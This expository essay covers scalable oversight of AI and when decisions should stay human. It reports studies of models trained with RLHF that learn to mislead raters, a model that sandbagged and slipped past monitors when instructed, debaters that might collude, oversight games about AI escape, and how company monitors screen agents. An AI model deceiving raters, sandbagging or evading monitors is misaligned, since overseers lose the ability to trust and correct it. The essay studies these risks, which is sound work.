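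Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with real raters, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, a general one based on people's preferences among chatbot answers and one built for the task. Raters then had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story available to them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

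| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | Up by 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, they defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests the raters thought of. The result for programs is less surprising than it sounds, because training rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests.

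The result for stories has a bigger problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, too little text remained to determine the right answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When they gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model, and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

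Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human raters. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and write that this has happened in commercial systems trained on their users' reactions. They object that the experiment provides little evidence of how large the effect is in normal training.

The faulty setup still shows that a model can learn to persuade when it has no way to work out the right answer and the reward model has no way to check it. Those conditions are a flaw in a reading test, but they are normal for a 40-year pension plan, because nobody can yet check what will happen by 2066.

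### AI-written critiques

The simplest way to help a rater is to provide an AI system that looks for faults. A reader who missed that a summary leaves out a death can easily confirm the omission once shown the right page. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people given these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them.

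Two years later, OpenAI tested a model that critiques computer code. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than the paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

The method fails when the critic leaves out a flaw. Saunders and colleagues found that models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into a critique. A critique that reports no flaws is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound, especially if the critic and the system it criticises are copies of the same model.

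### Debate before a human judge

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Each model therefore has a reason to point out flaws in the other's claims. Supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best strategy.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that a weaker judge could supervise more capable AI systems by having them debate each other. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, using a weak image classifier that could see only six pixels as the judge. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing them. In a 2024 study led by Akbir Khan, people answered questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 60% of the time unaided and 88% of the time after following a debate between models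 that had the text.

In both experiments, the judge lacked evidence that the debaters could show. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the gains were smaller when researchers extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. In those areas, the judge may have all the facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning. The gains are relative to *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. This comparison may overstate the benefit of debate, because consultancy is artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't have given.

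More recent results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before the debate to separate its effect from prior knowledge. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the study counts as a benefit that carries over, but with a p-value of 1.0 the result is no evidence of one. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate clearly helped the human judges in the main test, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, which is too often for a final check in a hospital or court.

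Debate also relies on the debaters to oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) points out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. For example, a pension plan that promises everyone more money is easier to argue for than one that doesn't.

### Breaking the work into parts

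Another approach is to divide a task into parts small enough for a person to check. In 2021 OpenAI used this method to train a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and so on up to the full book, so a rater could judge any step by reading a few pages. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the model's summaries as highly as the average human-written one. Many of the others read like lists of events, perhaps because the connections that make a novel coherent rarely appear within a single passage.

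The method has worked better in mathematics, where solutions divide easily into steps. In 2023 OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of solutions and trained a reward model on them. The model picked a correct solution from many attempts at each problem 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites this study as evidence that supervising the steps can work better than supervising the outcome.

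However, small undetected errors add up. If each of 100 parts has a 1% chance of containing one, and the chances are independent, the whole has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Other errors lie in how the parts fit together. One chapter of the pension plan may assume that immigration will rise and another that it will fall, and two economists who each read a different chapter would each approve the one they read. A system could similarly hide a harmful function in a program by spreading it over several files.

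### Training strong models on weak labels

Perhaps supervisors don't need to be right all the time. A capable model may already have learned the difference between, say, safe and dangerous code, and rough labels may be enough to tell it that this is the distinction they want. OpenAI tested this idea in 2023 with a weak model in the role of the human supervisor. The weak model labelled examples, and a strong model learned from those labels, including the wrong ones. The usual measure of success is:

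performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Researchers can study this question by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. If the weak model gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong one gets 81% after training on its labels and 90% after training on correct ones, the strong model has recovered 21 of the 30 percentage points between 60% and 90%, or 70% of the gap. In OpenAI's experiments, a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 could train GPT-4 to perform almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This required an adjustment that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer when confident. The method worked much less well for training reward models. These predict human preferences, which is the task people would most like to use the method for.

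A strong model can also learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. This is unlikely if the mistakes are random. But if raters consistently prefer flattery, telling them what they like fits the labels better than telling the truth, and a more capable model will be better at discovering this.

AI systems have since become good at improving the method. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 Anthropic study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem for five days, at a cost of $18,000, and recovered 97% of the gap. Human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days. The result comes from the company that sells the model, and the task suited the agents well because it had a numerical score to improve. Computing that score requires correct labels, which nobody has for pension plans, so nobody could measure how much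 of the gap an AI system had recovered there.

### How the odds change with the gap

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how often oversight would succeed as the capability gap between the supervised system and its overseer grows. They had LLMs play four games, with one side as the "Guard" and the other as the "Houdini" trying to defeat it. In one, the Houdini hid a fault in a program, and the Guard had to detect it. In another, the Guard judged a debate. The others were Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer, and a war game in which an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company.

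They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in points into a chance of winning:

Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. Each model had a separate rating for each game and role, and a general rating based on public votes on chatbots' answers. The next table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the Houdini's *general* rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

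| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every link has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each link. Whether it's worth adding links depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. Suppose a Houdini is 1,000 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, and each of those points is worth one point in the game. Suppose also that a Guard has a 700-point advantage in the game against an equally capable Houdini. If the first Guard supervises the Houdini directly, it is 300 points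 behind in the game and wins 15% of the time. With five links of 200 points each, every Guard is 500 points ahead and wins about 95% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 76% of the time.

If the checker has no advantage over an equally capable system, the same five links succeed less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for direct supervision. Nesting can multiply an advantage the checker already has but can't create one, so a chain of AI supervisors only helps with tasks where checking is easier than cheating.

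A 76% chance of success is poor if people have to rely on it repeatedly. If each new generation of models needs such a chain, and a single failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control through three generations is 0.76³, or about 44%.

The games differ greatly from real supervision. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and most of the models are now old. Engels and colleagues also treat the links as independent, though they acknowledge that errors at one link could make errors at the next more or less likely. One result is more hopeful than the totals. Stronger models were better at writing faults that worked, but no better than weaker models at hiding working faults from the Guard.

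### What people still do in AI research

AI companies are already supervising agents that do part of their researchers' work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

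People still set the priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or release a system. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had also needed at least one human intervention.

That last figure may mean that agents often go wrong, or that researchers watch them closely and like to steer. It covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out cases where someone should have stepped in but didn't. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

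Anthropic measures AI's role in its research and development on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area of the work Anthropic measured.

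Both companies are reporting on themselves. Anthropic derived its figure from internal records such as Slack messages. The two sets of numbers measure different things, so they can't be compared. The companies also have reasons to exaggerate how much the agents do, to impress investors, and how much control people have, to reassure regulators.

Anthropic supervises its agents mostly with automatic systems. By its account, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its main internal platform, and in August they made over a billion decisions. An automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Another system reviews the agents' records afterwards. Mint reported that this system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review, and that about 50 of them reach a person.

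Software has flagged 2,000 transcripts for every one that a person sees. That may be a sensible use of people's time, because reviewers of routine requests often approve dangerous ones. But these people are mainly supervising the monitors' choices, and they learn about the agents' behaviour only from what the monitors pass on.

### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI's monitors also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a task. This could give supervisors a large advantage, because they might find a bad plan before the model acts on it. But it works only if the text reflects what the model will do. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo reported.

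Monitoring a model's written reasoning became less dependable in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include incriminating information, than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

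Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to hide something. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, monitors also flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. But OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor, so the drop may partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed. The company concludes that developers need auditing methods that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

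Competition may make the problem worse. Reports that Astra uses a new design, the looped transformer, alarmed several safety experts, according to Fortune (2026). They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until models reason in ways nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

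### Who checks the last checker?

When people can't read the work themselves and rely on AI systems to check it, they have to trust those systems. A second AI system could check the first, but then the second needs checking too. Some proposals deliberately use such a series. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one called recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, which help to train more powerful ones. The series has to stop somewhere, and people need a reason to trust the last checker other than another AI system's approval.

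One answer is to use checkers who didn't build the system and don't profit from it. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic has since repeated its plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). METR's review shows that outsiders can catch a weak argument, but they could recognise this weakness because people have long experience with bad surveys.

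The other answer is to audit samples. People can't read every transcript, but they can read some thoroughly and compare their verdicts with the checker's. At Anthropic, the 50 transcripts that reach people each week are those its software ranks highest, so they can reveal false alarms but not what the software overlooked. To find what it overlooked, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

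Suppose auditors read 50 unflagged transcripts a week for a year and find nothing wrong in any of the 2,600. By the rule of three, they can be fairly sure that the software overlooks a problem in fewer than about 0.12% of unflagged transcripts. With a million unflagged transcripts a week, it could still miss up to about 1,200 problems weekly. Random audits also assume that the auditors would recognise a problem, which becomes doubtful when the system is more capable than they are.

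The strongest objection to relying on several AI checkers is that they may all fail at once. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, both miss only 1%. But if they learned from similar data and share a blind spot covering 5% of errors, both miss about 5.3%, even though each still misses 10% in total. Adding a third checker of the same kind would lower this only to about 5.0%, compared with 0.1% if all three were fully independent. A company that counts how often its checkers agree would count these shared misses as agreement.

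AI checkers also share a tendency to give in to argument. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how LLMs respond when a user disputes their answer. They gave way less often when their answer had been correct. But rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded them more often, whether or not the reasoning was right, and a brief, confident assertion changed their answer 84.5% of the time. If the system under review can argue back, an AI checker may end up approving whatever that system defends most confidently. Showing the checker only the work, in a new session, would probably be safer.

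Using models from different developers should reduce shared errors, but only to a limited extent, because most of them learn from much the same human text. Developers can measure the remaining shared errors by planting faults, as the insurer did with its false claims. For example, they could train a model to pursue a hidden goal and see whether any of the checkers reports it. They don't have to trust the checkers to run this test, because they already know the fault is there. But a system more capable than its developers may have faults they would never think to plant.

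## Should some decisions stay human even if machines judge better?

Even if developers found every such fault, and a hospital knew that a system predicted its patients' futures better than its doctors, it might still be wrong to let the system choose their treatment. A decision depends on both how likely each outcome is and how much it matters, and skill at forecasting doesn't settle the second.

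Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat these as separate tasks. Prediction means using known information to generate new information, such as the chance that a lump is cancer. Judgement, in the narrow sense these three economists give the word, means working out the payoff of each action in each situation that might arise. The decision-maker then picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

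expected payoff of an action = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × payoff of the action in that situation)

Textbook decision theory takes the payoffs as known, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that someone has to spend time and effort discovering them. In one of their examples, a program estimates from a scan that a mass in a man's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. The scan doesn't show how good or bad a biopsy would be in each case, or how good or bad it would be to do nothing, so somebody has to work out those six payoffs before deciding.

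### A drug that lengthens life and makes it worse

Imagine a patient with advanced cancer who can expect 12 fairly comfortable months without treatment. A drug would give her 24 months if the tumour responds and 10 if it doesn't, which are equally likely outcomes, but she would feel ill the whole time. Her choice depends on how much she values a month on the drug compared with a comfortable one. The table gives the drug's value in comfortable months, to compare with the 12 without it.

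| Worth of one month on the drug | If the tumour responds | If it doesn't | Average | Choice without a test | Choice if a perfect test predicts the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.6 | 14.4 | 6.0 | 10.2 | Refuse | Accept only if it will respond |
| 0.9 | 21.6 | 9.0 | 15.3 | Accept | Accept only if it will respond |

With a perfect test, patients who put the figure at 0.6 and 0.9 would make the same choice, even though they would choose differently without it. A patient who puts it at 0.4 would still refuse. So better prediction can make some differences in values irrelevant to the choice, but a doctor still needs to know what each patient cares about. Even the calculation may be wrong for a particular patient. If her daughter is getting married in 18 months, she might take the drug at 0.4, because being alive on that day matters more to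 her than the total.

Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement make each other more valuable, as long as judgement isn't too difficult. At 0.6, the test raises the patient's average from 12 to 13.2 comfortable months, but only if she has worked out what she wants.

They also assume that only humans can make this kind of judgement, on the grounds that in 2019 an AI system had no real way to infer what people value. That was a reasonable assumption for an economic model, but it can't show that machines will never do it. Working out what is good for one person is partly a prediction problem, and a system could interview the patient at length or learn from thousands of earlier patients who said afterwards whether they regretted the drug. In *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that a payoff can only be learned by living through the situation. If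 so, someone facing cancer for the first time may be a poor judge of her own payoffs, and other patients' experience could help her.

A court could use the New York bail algorithm to reduce crime or to jail fewer people. To choose between these, it has to decide how many nights in jail for people who would have done no harm are acceptable to prevent one robbery. Defendants, victims and taxpayers have conflicting interests, so they would disagree in a survey, and somebody would still have to decide how much weight each group gets.

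### Decisions that demand wisdom

Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist who created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966, was troubled that users believed the program was intelligent. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about tasks that people should not give to computers. In a passage quoted by Berry (2024) in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions and may even get some right, but he objects that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

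He concluded that since nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise, people ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Read strictly, that prohibition would end once somebody built a wise computer. But he also made a claim with no such limit, quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), that however intelligent machines become, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans."

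Weizenbaum defended the stronger claim against John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI at Stanford University who had written a hostile review. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. But he thought its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs, because a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a person who grows up among people. He also opposed psychotherapy by machine even if it "cured" people, comparing it to lobotomy, which had "cured" certain disorders but done terrible harm. He feared that patients who confided in a program would come to see themselves as objects, as he thought many surgeons did after years of cutting and sewing.

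In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's, even though their experience is enormously different. He denied that lobotomy cured anybody if it destroyed part of their personality. He thought it was too early to build a psychiatric program, but asked whether one would be immoral if it went through medicine's usual tests for benefits and side effects.

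McCarthy is more convincing about psychotherapy than about alien intelligence. If treatment by a machine changes how patients see themselves, that is a side effect researchers could look for in a trial. His argument about alien intelligence uses the example of deaf-blind people, but they still get hungry, depend on their families and know that they will die. A computer shares none of this, so their example is little evidence of how well it could understand a frightened patient.

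In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, the late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished judgement from "reckoning", his term for what computers do when they manipulate input representations. Judgement, he argued, requires a commitment to the world that the representations are about. If his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it, and would look for a mistake, suspecting that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk. He thought that a system could judge in this sense only if it had something to lose and cared about the truth. He also used the example of childcare. A child left in charge might protest after a catastrophe that he did everything he was told, and parents leave their children with adults because no list of instructions covers everything that matters.

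Checking an implausible result is partly an engineering problem. Software can reject a reading that is physically impossible, and the tests with drones and greenhouses measured how well AI agents investigate subtler surprises. A system can make such checks without *caring* about the result, and it's not obvious why a patient should mind. The program that screens diabetics' eyes doesn't care about blindness, but it detects most of the disease. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Cantwell Smith's idea of judgement is highly idealised. It may be a good standard for intelligence, but its implications for when to use AI are less clear than he suggests. Many human decisions would also fall short of that standard, including those of a loan officer with 14 seconds per application. His argument is stronger for open-ended jobs like childcare, where a person who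 loves the child, or at least dreads an accident, has a reason to watch for dangers that nobody listed.

### Learning from yesterday's decisions

In *The AI Mirror*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) worries about what AI systems learn from people. She compares AI to a mirror because systems trained on human data reflect the errors, biases and failures of wisdom that people are trying to leave behind. The mirror also distorts, as Lee (2025) points out in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, and what it reflects is the past.

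In 1960, American banks often refused credit to a married woman unless her husband signed. A lending model trained on bank records from that year might have predicted the loan officers' decisions almost perfectly. The practice changed because people came to think it unjust, which they could not have learned from the records. Vallor wants people to do more of this moral rethinking. In a passage quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, she calls for a movement guided by "creative practical wisdom", in which people jointly explore new and better moral possibilities. Practical wisdom, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, is the ability to see what a particular situation requires when no rule settles it.

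Technology and Society's *Book Review* finds Vallor most convincing about bias and her answers to other questions more mixed. Her mirror metaphor suits a model that copies loan officers. It fits an LLM less well, because the training text includes the arguments of reformers and their opponents, and the LLM can produce either on request. It also fits poorly with a system like AlphaZero, which found strategies no human had played. But AlphaZero had a fixed definition of winning. A bank that rewards its model for repayments will get a better lender by that measure, but it will still need people to ask whether the measure is fair to married women.

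Vallor also warns of "moral deskilling". People who leave hard choices to machines may become worse at making them, just as drivers who always follow a navigation system may lose the ability to read a map. Better machines would increase this danger, since people would practise less.

### Answering for a decision and listening to the person

Someone also has to answer for a decision, which means explaining it, accepting the blame if it was wrong and putting things right. A program can produce an explanation, but it can't pay damages and a court can't meaningfully punish it. Its owner can explain the decision, pay damages and be punished. The company behind the eye-screening software, for example, has accepted liability for its diagnoses. Accountability therefore requires a person or organisation to be responsible for the system, but they don't have to decide each case themselves. This may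 even work better than holding individual reviewers responsible, because a company can correct a mistake that its program makes in every clinic, which blaming a hurried reviewer wouldn't do.

Liability is less satisfactory where money can't make up for the harm. If a soldier deliberately kills civilians, a court can try him. If an autonomous weapon kills them because of a fault nobody foresaw, perhaps nobody has committed a crime. A government could still pay compensation, but the families might reasonably want the decision to have been made by someone who could have refused.

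People also want a hearing. A good enough program could read the letter from the loan applicant who had missed payments while she was in hospital, and it could then change the result. This practical reason for a human hearing would weaken as programs improved. But a defendant facing prison may want more than an accurate reading of his statement. Weizenbaum wrote that a person is dehumanised whenever he is treated as "less than a whole person". A judge knows what it is to fear losing a home or a child, and she has to look at the defendant when she sentences him.

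A hearing is worth much less if the judge is bored or prejudiced. An innocent defendant would presumably prefer a machine that acquits him to a sympathetic judge who convicts him. The person affected can also give up the claim to be heard. A bank customer might gladly accept a two-second answer from a program, provided she could talk to someone if it went against her. The argument therefore supports a right to ask for a human decision better than it supports requiring one for everybody. Criminal punishment is a harder case, because a conviction expresses a community's condemnation, and it's difficult to see how a program could condemn anyone on the community's behalf.

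### A hundred deaths a year

Keeping medical decisions human can lead to more deaths if a machine would judge better. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 100,000 emergency patients a year. Its doctors make fatal errors in 300 cases, and a well-tested system would make fatal errors in 200. If the hospitals insist on human decisions, 100 more people die each year, which is an additional risk of 1 in 1,000 per patient.

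Some patients might accept that risk, but it seems wrong to impose it on the rest. If the hospitals let people choose, and a typical 10% of patients asked for a doctor, about 10 more people would die each year than if the system treated everyone, all of them among those who asked for a doctor. Letting a doctor overrule the system might not prevent these deaths, because people in the studies of bail and diagnosis often did worse than the machine.

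Human judgement is also biased and inconsistent. In New York, judges differed in strictness, so whether similar defendants went free depended partly on which judge they got. An auditor can give a program the same file repeatedly, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this to a judge, who would remember the case. McCarthy similarly blamed programs' bad answers on wrong assumptions, which people can find and correct, rather than on rationality itself. But consistency is an advantage only if somebody corrects those assumptions, because a consistent program applies the same prejudice to every applicant.

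The argument from lives is hard to resist when everyone agrees on what counts as an error, such as a doctor missing a heart attack. But the cancer patient refused a drug that extends life from 12 months to 17 on average, and a hospital that measured only survival would record her refusal as a mistake. A system that performed better by this measure would give her the drug, even though she didn't want the extra five months.

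### Can a machine learn to be wise?

Weizenbaum's "now" allows that a machine could one day be wise, and a group of psychologists and computer scientists has proposed how to build one. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analytic methods can't solve. Such a problem may involve values that don't fit on a common scale, outcomes that nobody can list in advance, or a situation far outside anyone's experience. The result may also change what the person wants, as serious illness often does. By this account, the cancer patient's 0.6 makes her dilemma look more precise than it is. She may not be able to compare dignity with months of life, and after half a year on the drug she may care about different things.

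People handle such problems with rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and with stories about how events might unfold. These strategies often conflict. A doctor may have learned both to trust her own judgement and to trust people who know more. Johnson and colleagues think wisdom depends on *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking, which includes finding missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the result makes sense. In one example, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. She recognises the limits of her knowledge, looks for another perspective and is willing to defer to it.

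They argue that AI systems are especially weak at this, since LLMs often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance. Their suggested remedies include the following:

- A system could pause when its confidence falls below a threshold and seek outside verification.
- It could keep a reliability score for each source and lower the score when the source proves wrong.
- A separate module could audit its reasoning, or several independent systems could have to agree on critical tasks.
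- Developers could train a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then train it to act accordingly.

Johnson and colleagues would rather teach AI systems good strategies than a fixed set of "right" values, partly because people disagree about values and today's may be mistaken. One possible strategy is to favour inaction when an action might be harmful by one of several conflicting human norms. This would suit a system deciding whether to delete someone's files, but it would need many exceptions in an emergency ward, where waiting can kill.

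The paper proposes these designs but doesn't test them. The earlier findings it cites are mixed. For example, models could sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them but struggled to judge the strength of their evidence. Some agents in the more recent drone tests had the same difficulty. To measure wisdom directly, Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI systems detailed new versions of the dilemmas that psychologists use with people. Raters would score the reasoning as well as the choice, since a good choice can come from bad reasoning.

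This kind of scoring could reward advice that merely sounds wise. Johnson and colleagues warn that an output "may please a human judge for the wrong reasons", and the experiments with human feedback showed how training on approval can favour persuasive answers. Humility is easy to imitate. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 medical questions and get 100 wrong. The first adds "I may be mistaken" to every answer, so a patient can't use the warning to decide which ones to doubt. The second adds it to 150 answers, including 90 of the wrong ones. Its answers are then wrong 60% of the time with the warning and only about 1% of the time without it. A rater can't tell the systems apart from a single humble answer, but a researcher can by comparing all the answers with the outcomes.

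Researchers have no comparable test for how well a system weighs perspectives. An LLM can write a balanced paragraph about what a patient, her husband and her doctors want, and recommend that they all talk, but that advice suits almost every patient. A wise friend might know that this particular patient has already decided and is only afraid to tell her husband. People usually call someone wise after watching her make decisions for many years. They could in principle judge a machine the same way, though a new version every few months would keep interrupting the record. Johnson and colleagues accept that nothing can replace real-world experience and want society to introduce such systems slowly. They also leave open how people would recognise a machine wiser than themselves.

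### If the machine could predict everything

If a court had a predictor that was never wrong about whether a defendant would flee or commit a crime, several reasons for keeping a judge would disappear. Its forecasts would be accurate even if it worked unlike a human mind, had nothing at stake, and had learned from biased records. A judge who overruled a forecast because a defendant seemed trustworthy would only add mistakes.

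Even with perfect foresight, the court would have to decide whether it is just to jail a man for a theft he hasn't committed yet. This question would become more pressing, because the court could no longer say it was only guarding against a risk. The court would also have to decide how serious a future crime must be to justify a week in a cell, and someone would have to answer to the man for putting him there.

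A powerful enough predictor could also forecast people's values. It might predict that the cancer patient would refuse the drug after thinking about it for a month. If she is unconscious, that forecast could be the best guide her doctors have, and probably better than a relative's guess. If she is awake, they still have to ask her, because even a correct forecast of her consent doesn't give them permission to act. Similarly, few people would let an opinion poll replace an election, even if the poll were always right, because the winner's right to govern comes from the vote.

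These reasons support keeping patients and voters involved in decisions more than they support keeping experts involved. A patient's right to refuse a drug, for example, is no reason to have a radiologist read her scan if a program reads it better.

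## Will law and competition keep people in the decision?

Lawmakers have mostly tried to keep a person somewhere in high-stakes decisions, though they differ on how much that person must do. Competition often pushes the other way, because people are slow and expensive. The law may require a hospital to keep its radiologists even if it has an excellent program for reading scans. A hospital with a mediocre program may still drop its radiologists because a competitor has done so and now charges less.

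### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

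- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The oversight has to suit the risks and the system's autonomy, so a bank might comply with a human on the loop who watches the loan model and can switch it off. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can skip the second check where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match can lead police to detain an innocent person.

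Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. An insurer could warn its reviewers about automation bias and give them an override button without knowing whether they use it well. This is a serious gap because reviewers often miss errors even when they have the power to correct them.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. For uses such as lending and hiring, its start date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready in time, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

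### When a credit score is a decision

Europeans have an older protection in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

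A lender might hope to avoid all this by buying its scores from another company and having an employee sign the refusals. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a case of this kind in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

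The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if it played a "determining role" in whether the person got credit. The German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't have explained it properly because it wouldn't have known how SCHUFA had calculated it.

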